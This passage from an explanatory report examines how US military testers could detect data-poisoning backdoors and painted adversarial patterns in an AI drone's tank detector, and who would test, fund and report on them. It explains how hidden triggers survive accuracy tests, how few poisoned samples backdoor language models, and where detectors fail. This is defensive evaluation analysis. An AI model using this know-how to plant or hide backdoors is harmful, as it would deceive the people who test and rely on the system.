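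2. Lowering the score for anything shaped like a tank would fix the 100 errors but cause thousands of new ones on ordinary tanks.
3. Lowering the score for a white triangle fixes the 100 errors at almost no cost, because the ordinary pictures contain no triangles. Over many rounds, the weights shift in this direction.
4. The engineers freeze the weights, and the drone carries the association until somebody paints a triangle on a real tank.

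If the finished model used only two features, it might compute f = 0.9a − 0.7b, where a is 1 if the picture contains a tank shape, b is 1 if it contains a triangle, and each is otherwise 0. The drone reports a tank when f is above 0.5. An ordinary tank scores 0.9, but one marked with a triangle scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the drone doesn't report it. In a real model, the equivalent of the −0.7 is spread over many weights.

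Now suppose testers show the model 1,000 ordinary tanks and it finds 950. Its recall is 95 per cent, the same as a clean model's. Even if the test also includes ten marked tanks and the model misses them all, recall is still 950/1,010, or about 94 per cent, and most testers would attribute the difference to chance. They would discover the trigger only if they counted the marked tanks separately and saw that the model had missed all ten. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines as the share of inputs with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class.

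The test is even less useful if the testers take their images from the same poisoned collection. The test labels then list marked tanks as lorries, so the test counts the poisoned model's mistake as correct and a clean model's correct answer as wrong. In another trial in the radar study, the researchers altered a pixel in the training images. The model scored 99.3 per cent on test images with the same alteration but 92.68 per cent on clean ones, and without clean images they could not have measured the difference.

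Accuracy tests catch crude poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared two kinds of poisoning on simple models that sort small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Swapping labels visibly lowered accuracy. Hidden triggers worked 97 to 100 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures often stayed near normal. The largest loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures was 3.3 percentage points, when the attacker had poisoned a fifth of the data. An effectiveness tester can therefore treat crude poisoning as one more cause of poor performance, but needs another method to find hidden triggers.

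### How much poison is enough?

An attacker needs to alter very little of the largest training collections to change how a model behaves. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of the pictures, or 0.00025 per cent, and leaving the captions unchanged. The model then misclassified a picture of their choice in the intended way 60 per cent of the time.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poison as the training collection grows. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed into the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise,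 although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 per cent.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs in which researchers further trained an existing language model on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share of the data. No trigger worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

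Souly and colleagues also left open whether a trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it could. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text and kept all the later training clean. Their largest model acted on one kind of trigger for 92.7 per cent of test prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded, and on another kind for only 10.5 per cent. Before the later training, poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks and clean ones averaged 58.3 per cent, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning.

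### From language models to tank detectors

These numbers do not carry over directly to military image models. The public radar collection in the studies above has only 233 training images of the BTR-70, a Soviet-designed armoured personnel carrier. An attacker who added 250 poisoned images of it would more than double that number, and somebody would probably notice. People can also check a few thousand images by eye, which they cannot do with 260 billion tokens.

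Extra clean data probably offers little protection here too. If an army collected another million pictures of ordinary tanks and lorries, none would contain the triangle, so the model would have nothing from which to unlearn it. Rare targets may be especially exposed. *RPP* (2026) found that when some classes had far fewer examples than others, poisoning 0.3 per cent of the data could give a success rate above 95 per cent. Military collections are likely to be unbalanced in the same way, with many pictures of lorries and few of missile launchers.

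The language-model results apply most directly to systems built on a model that somebody else trained on public data, including the language model that summarises the drone's sightings. All of this evidence comes from experiments, and Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers outside experiments.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

Testers cannot try every possible mark. Ten shapes in ten colours, ten sizes and a hundred positions make 100,000 marks, and pairs of those marks make about 5 billion combinations. The National Academies committee called testing against all triggers intractable.

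TrojAI's teams tried to detect triggers without knowing what they were, and usually without the training data, because many buyers receive only a finished model. Two methods did best. Weight analysis compares statistics of the model's weights with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for one small change, d, that brings f(x + d, w) below the threshold for nearly every tank image x. If such a change exists, the model is suspect. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, though it takes far more computing.

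The results give little reason to trust a detector when it reports that a model is clean. In a test on language models, the four best detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. The sample was small, and in a similar comparison on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers made little difference to most detectors. But a trigger that works half the time might still be useful to an enemy with a hundred tanks. Detectors built for one kind of model also often failed on another, so a tester could not assume that one designed for text would work on radar images.

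Natural trojans, which arise without sabotage, caused false alarms. They also make it harder to tell from the model alone whether a weakness is a cyber problem or a performance problem. A detector that misses tanks on sand because of lopsided training data is as bad for an infantry company as one that misses tanks with triangles because of sabotage. The difference matters a great deal to the security staff, though, because a saboteur may still have access to the image store. Whoever finds such a weakness should tell both the evaluators and the security staff.

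Nobody can yet be sure of removing a trigger without harming the model, though access to the training data helps. *SAGE* (2026) uses verified examples to clean poisoned training data. In tests against four attacks on a standard set of everyday pictures, the triggers still worked between 13 and 46 per cent of the time after cleaning, and the model lost at most 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. A rival method suppressed three of the four triggers better but left the model right only about half the time.

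### What testers can demand

To look for poisoning properly, testers need the training images and their history, the model itself, and clean test images from a source the attacker could not reach. The Department of Defense requires programs to give them much of this. The program manager must ensure access to the training data, its metadata (such as records of where the images came from), and the model's technical specifications. The manager must also make the trained model and "relevant" developer datasets available to the group that plans the tests. The test strategy must include data cards, documents that describe a dataset's sources and how people labelled it.

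Other access depends on the contract, so the manual tells testers to work with the program manager on terms covering the developer's computing environment, the model's trained weights and the training methods. The standard is "sufficient detail to evaluate developer's model performance results", which is not quite the same as enough detail to investigate sabotage. A developer who bought a ready-made model may not have its training data. Reese and colleagues built their programme around this problem.

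The manual also does not explicitly require the independent, withheld test set to come from a different source than the developers' data. It requires only that the two share no items, so the test set could include another photograph from the same dishonest supplier, showing a different marked tank with the same false label. Testers would be safer photographing vehicles themselves and checking the labels by hand.

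### The National Academies' division of labour

In 2023 the National Academies committee proposed that the US Air Force divide the work between testing and cyber defence. Testing would uncover attacks that lower the model's general performance, and cyber defences would stop the enemy from reaching the training and test data or querying the model. Because nobody can test for every trigger, testers would plant a simulated one, make the model fail, and check whether a monitoring program detected the failure.

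This works well for a break-in. It also puts most of the effort into prevention, which makes sense when detection is so unreliable. Cyber testers would still have to find out whether the defences work, and the committee acknowledged that the Air Force could not test for every possible breach.

The division works less well for staged behaviour, because nobody can deny the enemy access to data that he supplies by driving past. The committee knew about this route but relied on red teams to explore it. It proposed monitors for attacks that degrade overall performance, but these may miss a drone that mistakes one marked tank for a lorry, because its report looks routine. A range crew could test for the white triangle in an afternoon, but only if the people who check the images or guard the image store had told them about it.

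### Copying and querying the model

Besides copying a model, an attacker can use its responses to reconstruct some of its training data, which the committee called model inversion. An enemy might learn from the drone's detector which of his vehicles the engineers had never photographed. The committee also warned that a model trained too heavily against known attacks might reveal which attacks its owners had prepared for.

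These attacks on confidentiality belong in cyber testing. The drone keeps working normally while the enemy queries it, so a flight test would not reveal the attack. Cyber testers can check who is able to query the model over a network, and how often. They also need to query a drone on a workbench, as an enemy who had captured one would.

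## Who does the testing, and who pays, under each label?

Testers could put a pattern painted on an enemy tank under any of the three labels, even though the enemy can paint it without breaking into a computer or switching on a transmitter. The label determines who plays the enemy and where the test takes place, but it has less effect on who pays, because the program manager has to find most of the money in every case. The Pentagon's rules call for certified teams to attack networks and to create a hostile signal environment, but don't specify one for attacking a model.

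### If the pattern is a cyberattack

Under the cyber label, a cyber red team would do the testing. In an operational test, the Department of Defense requires the red team to meet DoD Instruction 8585.01, its instruction on cyber red teams. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-making agency, must also have certified the team if the test takes place on the military's own information networks.

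The certification seems mainly intended to protect the networks, since a red team's mistake on a live one could disrupt real operations. The Department of War's manual on developmental cyber testing waives the certification requirement on closed-loop test ranges, where testers also don't need an authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system on a military network. A laboratory team could therefore feed doctored pictures to the drone's detector on an isolated range without an NSA certificate.

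The system's owner and the test team also have to agree on rules of engagement. For developmental cyber tests, these include lists of what the team may attack and what it must leave alone. The test plan states how freely the team may move around inside the system and explore what it finds. These terms make sense for a maintenance laptop but less so for the painted pattern, because the team never enters the drone and the tank's owner may be more concerned about whether the paint will wash off.

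One cyber rule would be useful here, though. It bars planners of developmental cyber tests from leaving out a component because they know it will fail. If the engineers already knew that stripes fool the detector, the program office could not drop the detector from the plan for that reason.

OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) describes how the Navy organises a red team test. In 2019, OPTEVFOR's commander ordered its cyber division to set up and maintain a certified red team. The team may work on Navy systems classified up to top secret, but for now only on site. When a test calls for a remote attack, the division has to bring in another red team that the NSA has certified and the Navy has authorised.

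If the Navy bought the drone, planning would start at least nine months before the test with a request for documents such as network diagrams, software versions, firewall settings and technical manuals. The list does not include training images or model weights, and the handbook never mentions AI or machine learning. Planners can request additional items, but they would have to know which ones they need.

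The planner then looks for critical components and for interfaces through which an attacker could gain access. OPTEVFOR suggests looking for Ethernet and USB connections, and for words such as "processor" and "controller" in the system's description. The planner would probably include the computer that runs the detector but might leave out the camera, because OPTEVFOR's examples of physical interfaces are ports, disks and user terminals, although it also urges planners to be creative.

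The red team works in four stages: reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation and post-exploitation. OPTEVFOR defines a cyber deficiency as a weakness, or chain of weaknesses, that lets an enemy affect the mission "from a specific foothold". The tank crew has no foothold in the drone. A planner could argue that a tank under the flight path is a kind of foothold, much as MITRE treats the physical scene as a form of access to a model, but nothing in the handbook prepares a red team to use it.

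The Navy's cyber division can bring in missing skills by calling on outside organisations for "non-traditional tests", such as those of radio-frequency systems or a ship's machinery. These organisations take part in the planning from the start. A machine-learning group could join in the same way if someone realised early enough that testing the drone required one.

### If the pattern is electromagnetic warfare

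The spectrum label is the least natural, because the tank crew transmits nothing. A planner could still choose it because the survivability manual defines the spectrum very broadly, to include visible light. The program manager would then have to provide a spectrum team certified by one of the military services.

The Department of Defense wants spectrum teams' test plans to cover frequencies, transmitter power, antenna patterns, and how strong a jamming signal must be, relative to the genuine one, to have an effect. The teams may also have to limit their signal power to avoid damaging local electronics. Most of this expertise would go unused in testing a painted tank, because the paint transmits no signal.

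The spectrum team would be more useful as a partner. An enemy who paints his tanks will probably also jam the drone's video link, and an operator with a broken-up picture is less likely to spot a tank the detector missed. Testing the pattern with a perfect video link could therefore make the company look safer than it is.

Established specialists are short of equipment too. In the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E asked for mobile instruments to record the radio signals on a range so that analysts can reconstruct what happened. It also reported that recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated for operational testing. A program that chose the spectrum label for its painted tank would have to wait with other programs for scarce test equipment.

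### If the pattern is part of the realistic enemy

The operational test agency would run this trial itself, with an opposing force in place of a red team. For example, the infantry company might fly the drone on 20 missions. On ten, chosen at random, the opposing force would use tanks with the pattern, and on the other ten, tanks with ordinary camouflage. The company would not know which to expect. Evaluators would compare the two sets of missions by how many tanks the company found in time and how many took it by surprise.

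Somebody also has to validate the threat that the opposing force represents. The planning group asks an intelligence organisation to analyse the threat, help develop objects that represent it, and set criteria for accrediting stand-ins. This is reasonable for a missile that the enemy has flown for years, but much harder for a pattern that nobody has yet photographed on an enemy tank. When planners lack details of a specific threat, the Department of Defense lets them consider "categories or families of threats" in their risk assessment.

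The range might not have the right vehicles either. DOT&E asks for replica vehicles with realistic coatings and camouflage in a passage about enemy air defences, so the replicas would presumably be missile launchers and radars. Testers could still put a pattern on them, and an army that trains its drones to recognise tanks will probably want them to recognise launchers too.

To get any of this, testers need to put it in the program's test master plan, which records what the program manager and the testers have agreed to test and why. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires the plan to include ways to measure the system's susceptibility to attack, including "threats to AI components" where there are any. That phrase appears under survivability. The parts on effectiveness and suitability mention only "aspects" of AI-enabled systems and refer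 planners to the AI manual for details.

A tester who wants painted tanks on the range can therefore cite a rule. But the rule does not specify what pattern to paint, how many tanks to use or how many missions to run. A program manager could offer a laboratory test with doctored images instead, and the two would then argue about whether that test is realistic enough.

### No certified team for attacking models

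The table compares the three routes. The opposing force comes closest to having what the test needs, but someone still has to design the pattern under every label.

| Label | Who plays the enemy | Who certifies them | What the painted-tank test still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Red team | NSA, for work on military networks | A pattern designer, tanks and a range |
| Electromagnetic warfare | Spectrum team | A military service | A pattern designer and tanks |
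| Effectiveness | Opposing force | No certificate named | A pattern designer |

The Department of Defense's survivability manual lists certified teams for cyber and spectrum testing but none for attacks on a model, and its example working groups include none for AI. This doesn't necessarily mean the department has overlooked these attacks, since the same list of resources also includes no certified team for firing shells at vehicles, a threat it clearly hasn't overlooked.

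Certificates probably exist because hacking and jamming can harm people outside the test, while painting a tank cannot. The working groups are also only examples, and the program manager can set up others.

A Navy program that needs a test against network attacks can ask OPTEVFOR's cyber division to schedule time with the red team. The manuals describe no equivalent for adversarial patterns, so the program manager has no obvious team to ask. DARPA does have a program to develop an AI red team.

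Without a recognised team, it is also harder to rule out a weak pattern as the reason the drone finds every painted tank. Evaluators could partly solve this by first trying the pattern on a detector that it should defeat. If the pattern fails there too, they can learn very little about the drone from the range trial.

### Who has the skills?

The test needs someone who can calculate a pattern from a model and people who know how tank crews and infantry companies behave. Few testers are likely to have both kinds of knowledge. OPTEVFOR expects its cyber test planners to have a cyber background and possibly no knowledge of the system's mission, so the officer in charge of the test has to teach them.

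Cyber test teams are also busy. The Department of War tells planners to specifically address any "low-supply but high-demand" cyber test teams a program will need. DOT&E wants more of these teams, fully staffed and with more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols and systems that exchange data by radio.

DOT&E also wants these teams to know more about "AI and machine learning-based approaches to cyberspace attack and defense", which seems to mean using AI to attack or defend networks. Fooling an image detector is a different skill, though a specialist hired for network attack or defense might also have it.

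DOT&E asks for people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to test systems that contain AI. These testers could measure how far the drone's recall falls when the tanks are painted, but they might not know how to design the paint. Elsewhere in the chapter, DOT&E calls for recruiting more AI talent in general, but it doesn't specifically ask for people who can attack a model.

Any AI experts in the cyber and live fire planning groups could help, but advising on a plan takes less time than designing a pattern, trying it outdoors and improving it when it fails.

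The operational test agency already knows how to manage a battle with tanks, so it would probably be easier to lend it a machine-learning specialist than to teach a red team to run the battle. The specialist could design the patterns before the trial and give the opposing force stencils.

The main argument for using a red team is secrecy. The specialist needs the detector's weights to design the strongest pattern, and those weights would be valuable to an enemy. Red teams are used to handling dangerous information about American weapons. But the agency could adopt their procedures without putting them in charge of the trial.

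### The program manager's bill

The Department of Defense makes the program manager responsible for ensuring that red teams, spectrum teams, suitable ranges and expendable test equipment are available, and for the cost of fixing problems and testing again. The developmental cyber manual similarly requires the program manager to either use existing government test tools or fund new ones.

The Navy seems to split the cost of its red team, with the service paying to maintain the team and each program paying for the work on its own system. OPTEVFOR describes the team as "mission funded" and shared among programs, but it also requires the program office to pay for carrying out and reporting on each test. Most of the team are contractors, so the money must arrive at least 45 days before the test starts. If it is late, the cyber division may cancel the test.

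A Navy program's budget for cyber testing covers planning and execution, and can also include laboratories, outside teams and "capability development". Capability development money could pay for designing an adversarial pattern, but the program office would then be buying a new capability. For an ordinary network attack, it would hire a team that already has its tools.

The program manager has an incentive to avoid the test under every label. He is responsible for cost and schedule, and he has to pay for a test that could hurt both. If the drone misses tanks painted to fool it, he may also have to pay for new training images and a second trial.

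An advantage of the cyber label is that cyber testing is harder to leave out. The Navy requires it for every acquisition program that handles digital data, so the program office should have set money aside from the start. A tester who wants painted tanks may have to argue for them separately. But the cyber testing money helps only if the people who receive it can test the pattern, and the Navy's red team might spend all of it on the ground station.

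### Sharing the cost

Part of the expense is the initial setup. Suppose it costs $600,000 to hire specialists and build software for designing patterns, and another $50,000 to use them on each program. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar with others. Ten programs working separately would spend 10 × ($600,000 + $50,000) = $6.5 million. If they shared the specialists and software, they would spend $600,000 + 10 × $50,000 = $1.1 million.

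The first program manager to need a pattern would still have to pay $650,000, while the other nine programs would get most of the benefit, so he has a good reason to wait for someone else to go first. A shared budget would remove that incentive, which is probably also why the Navy keeps one red team instead of asking every program to hire its own hackers.

DOT&E wants to work with the military services and the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, to build test capabilities that many programs can share. It asked for up-to-date stand-ins for unmanned systems, places to operate several of them together, and a simulated range for autonomous systems. It did not ask for software for designing patterns, though such software would fit well with these plans.

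The requests also don't show how much anyone spends on such things. The only sum in the chapter is $530 million that the Missile Defense Agency received in fiscal 2025, mostly to start replacing two ageing ships that track missile tests. A set of stencils would cost very little by comparison, but someone would still have to own it and budget for it.

Congress also funds DOT&E directly, under separate headings for operational testing, live fire testing, and test activities and analyses. This money supports the office's oversight and some shared test work. Calling the painted tank a live fire matter would not by itself move the trial's cost from the program manager to DOT&E.

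### Fewer people to check the plans

DOT&E's influence comes more from its power to approve test plans than from its budget. Its staff could insist on adding painted tanks that a program manager had left out, but they would need enough time and knowledge of machine learning to notice the omission.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. In its chapter on resources, DOT&E mentioned "recent T&E workforce reductions" across the department and planned to study which skills the remaining testers lack. In 2026, news followed of the watchdog's criticism and of the end of the office's public reports.

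The cut probably matters most if the painted pattern is treated as an effectiveness problem. The Department of War requires a developmental cyber test before any official decides whether a system may run on a military network, so people outside DOT&E can insist on cyber testing. Those officials have no particular reason to ask about painted patterns. If the operational test agency doesn't ask either, and nobody at DOT&E has time to notice, the infantry company may first encounter a painted tank in war.

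## What has to be reported, and to whom, under each label?

Cyber test results go to the officials who decide whether a system may run on a military network and to the evaluators who judge its survivability. Effectiveness results go to the head of the service and, for major programs, to the Secretary and Congress before large-scale production. A finding about the painted tank could be reported under either label. Cyber testers might report that the drone recognises 90 per cent of tanks and has a vulnerability, while effectiveness testers might report the same results as a recognition rate of 68 per cent.

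### The fields in a test report

The Department of Defense's survivability manual has one table of what testers must put in their plans and another of what they must put in their reports. Both include detailed lists for cyber and spectrum testing, but neither has a row for attacks on models.

Cyber testers must report every action they take, whether or not it works. They record the time, the network addresses, the port (a numbered channel for network traffic), the tool and the privilege level (how much control the attacker has over the computer). They also list each vulnerability with a severity score and its identifier from the public database, if it has one.

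Spectrum testers report the jam-to-signal ratio, which is the strength of the jamming relative to the genuine signal. They also report how likely a sensor is to detect and identify a given enemy transmission, and how long the system takes to switch on the right protection.

The table below applies some of these fields to the painted pattern.

| Field | Entry for the painted pattern |
|---|---|
| Cyber: vulnerability identifier | Empty |
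| Cyber: severity score | Doubtful |
| Cyber: address, port and protocol | Empty |
| Cyber: privilege level and access gained | None |
| Cyber: tool used | The program that calculated the pattern |
| Cyber: root cause | Something in the training, hard to specify |
| Spectrum: jam-to-signal ratio | Empty |
| Spectrum: chance of identifying a transmission | Empty, though recall is a similar measure |
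| All threats: effect on the mission | Tanks missed, and what then happened to the company |
| All threats: time to recover | Time until the operator notices or engineers retrain the model |
| Lethality: enemy signature management | Loss of effect on the target, if the drone is armed |

The severity score is doubtful. The manual's example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which an analyst first chooses the attacker's route: a network, a neighbouring network, local access or physical contact with the device. None of these clearly describes a tank parked two kilometres away. An analyst could pick the closest option, but a low score might put the pattern far down the list of repairs even if it could make the company fail its mission.

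The rows that apply to every threat are more useful. For each category of threat, testers must report its effect on effectiveness and suitability and provide data on how the mission went during and after the attack. A conscientious tester could therefore report the painted tank fully under any label. But he would have no specific instruction to record which version of the model he tested, how much the pattern's designer knew about it, or how well random paint worked. Readers would need all three to judge how strong the pattern was and whether the result still applies after retraining.

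Signature management means controlling how a vehicle appears to sensors, which describes the tank crew's paint well. The Department of Defense includes it in the lethality row, where testers report how far the enemy can reduce a weapon's effect. If the infantry company's drone were armed, testers could report the finding there. But the drone only scouts, so it gets no lethality verdict and the row does not apply.

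One of the spectrum fields would also suit the painted pattern. It requires testers to evaluate how well a force can update its descriptions of enemy signals and send them to its equipment. For the drone, they would evaluate how quickly engineers can photograph the painted tanks, retrain the detector and load the new weights onto every drone. Under the cyber label, testers have only a general row on preventing repeat attacks, which covers this less specifically.

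The poisoned images fit the cyber fields much better, because an intruder in the image store leaves addresses, privilege levels and times to report. The risk is in the recovery row, where the manual gives "adversary access removed" as an example outcome. A team could truthfully write this after locking the intruder out, even if every drone still carried the white-triangle trigger in its weights.

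### Where cyber findings go

After a cyber test, the program must add the results to three security documents. The security assessment report records the weaknesses, the risk assessment report estimates how much they matter, and the plan of action and milestones lists what the program office will fix and by when. The program manager must also give the data to the authorising official, who decides whether the system can gain or keep its authority to operate. The manual's list of test activities has no matching step for spectrum results.

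Reporting the painted pattern as a cyber finding would have an advantage, because somebody would have to write a plan of action that records that the detector misses certain tanks, names a remedy and sets a date. An effectiveness report ends with recommendations, which a program office may find easier to put off.

The authority to operate would probably help less, because paint on a tank does not endanger a network. The authorising official might reasonably agree that the finding is serious and still approve the system.

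A program office might then treat his signature as proof that testing is complete. In a briefing on cyber testing, Standard (2021) listed excuses that operational test agencies had collected from programs. One was that the program had done enough testing through the security approval process or already had an authority to operate. Another was that the program was not under DOT&E's oversight and so did not have to follow its memo. The list predates the current manuals and comes from testers, who had a stake in the dispute. But the first excuse would be especially misleading in the case of the painted tank, since a drone can meet every network security requirement and still miss it.

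### Where effectiveness findings go

The operational test agency sends its report to the head of the service and the program manager. If the program is on the oversight list, DOT&E also receives the report, analyses the data independently and writes its own report. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, DOT&E's report goes to the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the services, Congress's defence committees and the official who decides on the program's next stage.

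The report must arrive before a major program goes beyond low-rate production, its first small run, but it doesn't have to be favourable. Officials could still order thousands of the drones after reading that they miss painted tanks.

A small drone may not be covered. Programs get onto the list because they are expensive, attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provide a critical capability. If the drone met none of these criteria, the instruction would not require a DOT&E report, and the committees might never hear about the paint. The army might also buy the drone through the route for urgent needs, which covers equipment that can reach troops in less than two years. Test strategies on that route include an assessment after deployment, so the finding could arrive when companies were already flying the drone.

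The two reporting routes overlap. The organisations that run live fire tests, including cyber tests, give their results to the operational test agency, which has to report how those results affect effectiveness. The program manager keeps one tracker for both deficiencies and vulnerabilities and reviews it in regular meetings. Testers also coordinate their operational and live fire reports with the Pentagon's chief information officer, whose staff use them for cybersecurity strategy. A finding about paint could therefore reach security staff even if nobody had called it a cyberattack.

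### Deadlines

Most of the deadlines depend on decisions about the program and not on a number of days.

| Document | Main recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan, for a listed program | DOT&E | 30 calendar days before the test |
| Cyber results in the security documents | Security and authorising officials | Updated for each acquisition decision |
| Operational test agency's report | Head of the service, program manager, and DOT&E if listed | "As soon as practical", and in time for the next decision or test phase |
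| DOT&E's report on a major program | Secretary and defence committees | Before the program leaves low-rate production |

The first deadline may matter most for the painted tank. If the plan that reaches DOT&E does not include a painted tank, DOT&E's staff have about a month to notice before the test starts. Adding one later means changing an approved plan.

The Navy has more steps between a cyber test and the final report. OPTEVFOR's handbook lists a scoring board for cyber survivability data, delivery of the data to DOT&E, an internal review board and a working group on the evaluation. If a red team had tested the pattern, the scoring board could accept the missed tanks as valid data but still find that they were not a cyber deficiency, because the team had no foothold in the drone.

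### One set of results, two numbers

The following numbers are invented. The drone correctly identifies 90 per cent of vehicles in ordinary paint and 35 per cent of vehicles with the pattern. Intelligence analysts expect the enemy to use the pattern in 40 per cent of encounters, which leaves 60 per cent without it. The average is:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68

If evaluators treat the pattern as part of a realistic enemy force, they might report that the drone identifies 68 per cent of vehicles in the conditions they expect. If they treat it as a cyberattack, they might report the 90 per cent from ordinary missions as the drone's performance and list the pattern separately as a vulnerability. Both reports would be accurate, but an official who read only the first page would get a very different impression of the drone depending on the report.

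The rules do not require the cyber report to take this form. Testers have to report what each vulnerability does to effectiveness, so the 35 per cent should appear somewhere under either label. The difference arises when one team writes the chapter on performance, another writes the chapter on vulnerabilities, and nobody combines the two.

The 68 per cent has its own weakness, which is that it depends on a guess about the enemy. If q is the share of encounters in which the enemy uses the pattern, the average is:

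(1 − q) × 0.90 + q × 0.35 = 0.90 − 0.55q

| Share of encounters with the pattern (q) | Average identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 84.5% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 35% |

If the army required an average of at least 75 per cent, the drone would pass as long as q was below 0.15/0.55, or about 27 per cent. An analyst who guessed that q was 25 per cent would approve the drone, and one who guessed 30 per cent would reject it, even though they agreed on all the results from the range.

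The value of q is also likely to change, because paint is cheap and an enemy who learns that the pattern works will use it on more tanks. The drone's owners will eventually notice and retrain the model, which should raise the 35 per cent. The instruction requires the program manager and testers to agree on what would trigger a new evaluation, such as a substantial change in the operating environment. A new pattern on enemy tanks would be a sensible trigger.

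Evaluators can also introduce a value of q by accident. The range trial in the earlier example had ten missions with the pattern and ten without. If the company met the same number of tanks on each mission and evaluators pooled all the results, they would get (0.90 + 0.35)/2 = 62.5 per cent. This figure assumes that q is 50 per cent, but the testers split the missions evenly to make a good comparison, not because anyone expected the enemy to paint half his tanks.

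The size of the trial matters too. If the drone identified 7 of 20 painted tanks, or 35 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 59 per cent. With q fixed at 40 per cent and the figure for ordinary paint taken as exact, that interval would put the average between 60 and 78 per cent. In this example, changing q from 10 to 80 per cent moves the average much further.

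Reporting "90 per cent, with a vulnerability" is not a safer choice, because the 90 is the average with q set to zero, which is also a guess about the enemy and probably a worse one. A clearer report would give the 90 and the 35 separately, then show the average for several values of q so that readers could see how much it depends on the enemy.

Effectiveness applies to the company and not to the detector, so these percentages don't establish it either. The company might do well with a detector that finds 68 per cent of tanks if the operator routinely checks the video by eye, and badly even at 84.5 per cent if he has learned to trust the drone.

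The label would still affect which rating the drone did worse on. According to DOT&E, the systems that fell short on effectiveness in fiscal 2025 could not complete a main mission, were unreliable, or performed poorly in some relevant conditions "against intended threats and targets". The painted tank fits the last of these well, so the drone might be rated "partially effective". Under the cyber label, it might instead be rated "effective" but "not survivable". A member of Congress could easily take that to mean that enemies can hack the drone or shoot it down, when the problem is that it cannot find tanks.

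### What Congress and the public can see

DOT&E's reports to the committees summarise the verdicts, assess whether the testing was adequate and recommend improvements. If nobody had tested the painted tank, the assessment of adequacy would be the natural place to tell Congress, but that would happen only if someone at DOT&E thought of the test. Of the 26 system evaluations in fiscal 2025 that included such an assessment, DOT&E found the testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The limitations it reported included unrealistic conditions on the range, networks that were off limits to cyber testers, and failure to test every operational use. When it approved plans, it often attached conditions about incomplete coverage of non-kinetic threats.

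The 2024 instruction tells testers to follow the system's classification guidance for both cyber and effectiveness reports. The exact pattern and the 35 per cent would probably be secret under either label, because an enemy who read them would know what to paint. The defence committees can receive classified reports. Within the Pentagon, people need both a clearance and a reason to see the data, and testers on another drone program might not know it exists.

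The label matters more for the public, which gets totals and summaries. If one of the systems that DOT&E marked down in fiscal 2025 for weakness to cyberattack had failed because of a painted pattern, a reader could not tell that failure from one caused by a stolen password. The public may see even less once the office's public reports end, although the instruction's requirement to report to the committees does not depend on publication.

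### Published findings on attacks against models

The introduction, executive summary and resources chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report contain no finding about an attack on a machine-learning model. The office therefore did not highlight such an attack among its main results, though an entry on an individual program could still mention one.

The nearest references in the DOT&E chapter on resources are under separate headings. The request for cyber testers who understand AI is under "Workforce", and the request for replica vehicles with camouflage and decoys is under "Enablers and Instrumentation". Neither passage mentions the other's subject.

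DOT&E also completed a report, *Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability*, for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The annual report gives its title and status but not its findings. The title suggests that the committee saw the problem as one of survivability, which would include cyberattack but could be much wider.

A lack of public findings could mean that the results are secret, that the models resisted attack, or that few people have tried. Some evidence supports the last explanation. DARPA officials planning SABER, a project to build a team for attacking battlefield AI, said that nobody was known to be assessing deployed military AI for such weaknesses in operational conditions. So nobody had demonstrated the theoretical attacks in practice in those settings, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of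 artificial intelligence*. The officials were arguing for a new project, and testers may have done more since. A second article from the same publication, *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (March 2025), names poisoning, physical patches and model theft as the dangers.

The magazine's first headline about the project describes the danger as cyberattack, and the second describes it as both cyber and electronic warfare attack. DOT&E could face the same choice of label if it published a result about a painted tank. Its annual report has a chapter on the Center for Countermeasures, where the decoy contest for drone teams is covered, and another on the Cyber Assessment Program. The result could go in either chapter or in the entry for the drone itself.

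## Should these attacks have a category of their own, or one combined test?

Testing the attack from beginning to end matters more than which chapter a finding appears in. The Pentagon could leave attacks on models with cyber testers, give them to effectiveness testers, or create a separate category with its own teams. It could also divide the work by the enemy's route of attack while keeping one risk assessment for the whole mission. The differences between these options are clearest in a combined attack, where a computer intrusion makes a later deception more effective.

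### An attack that changes route

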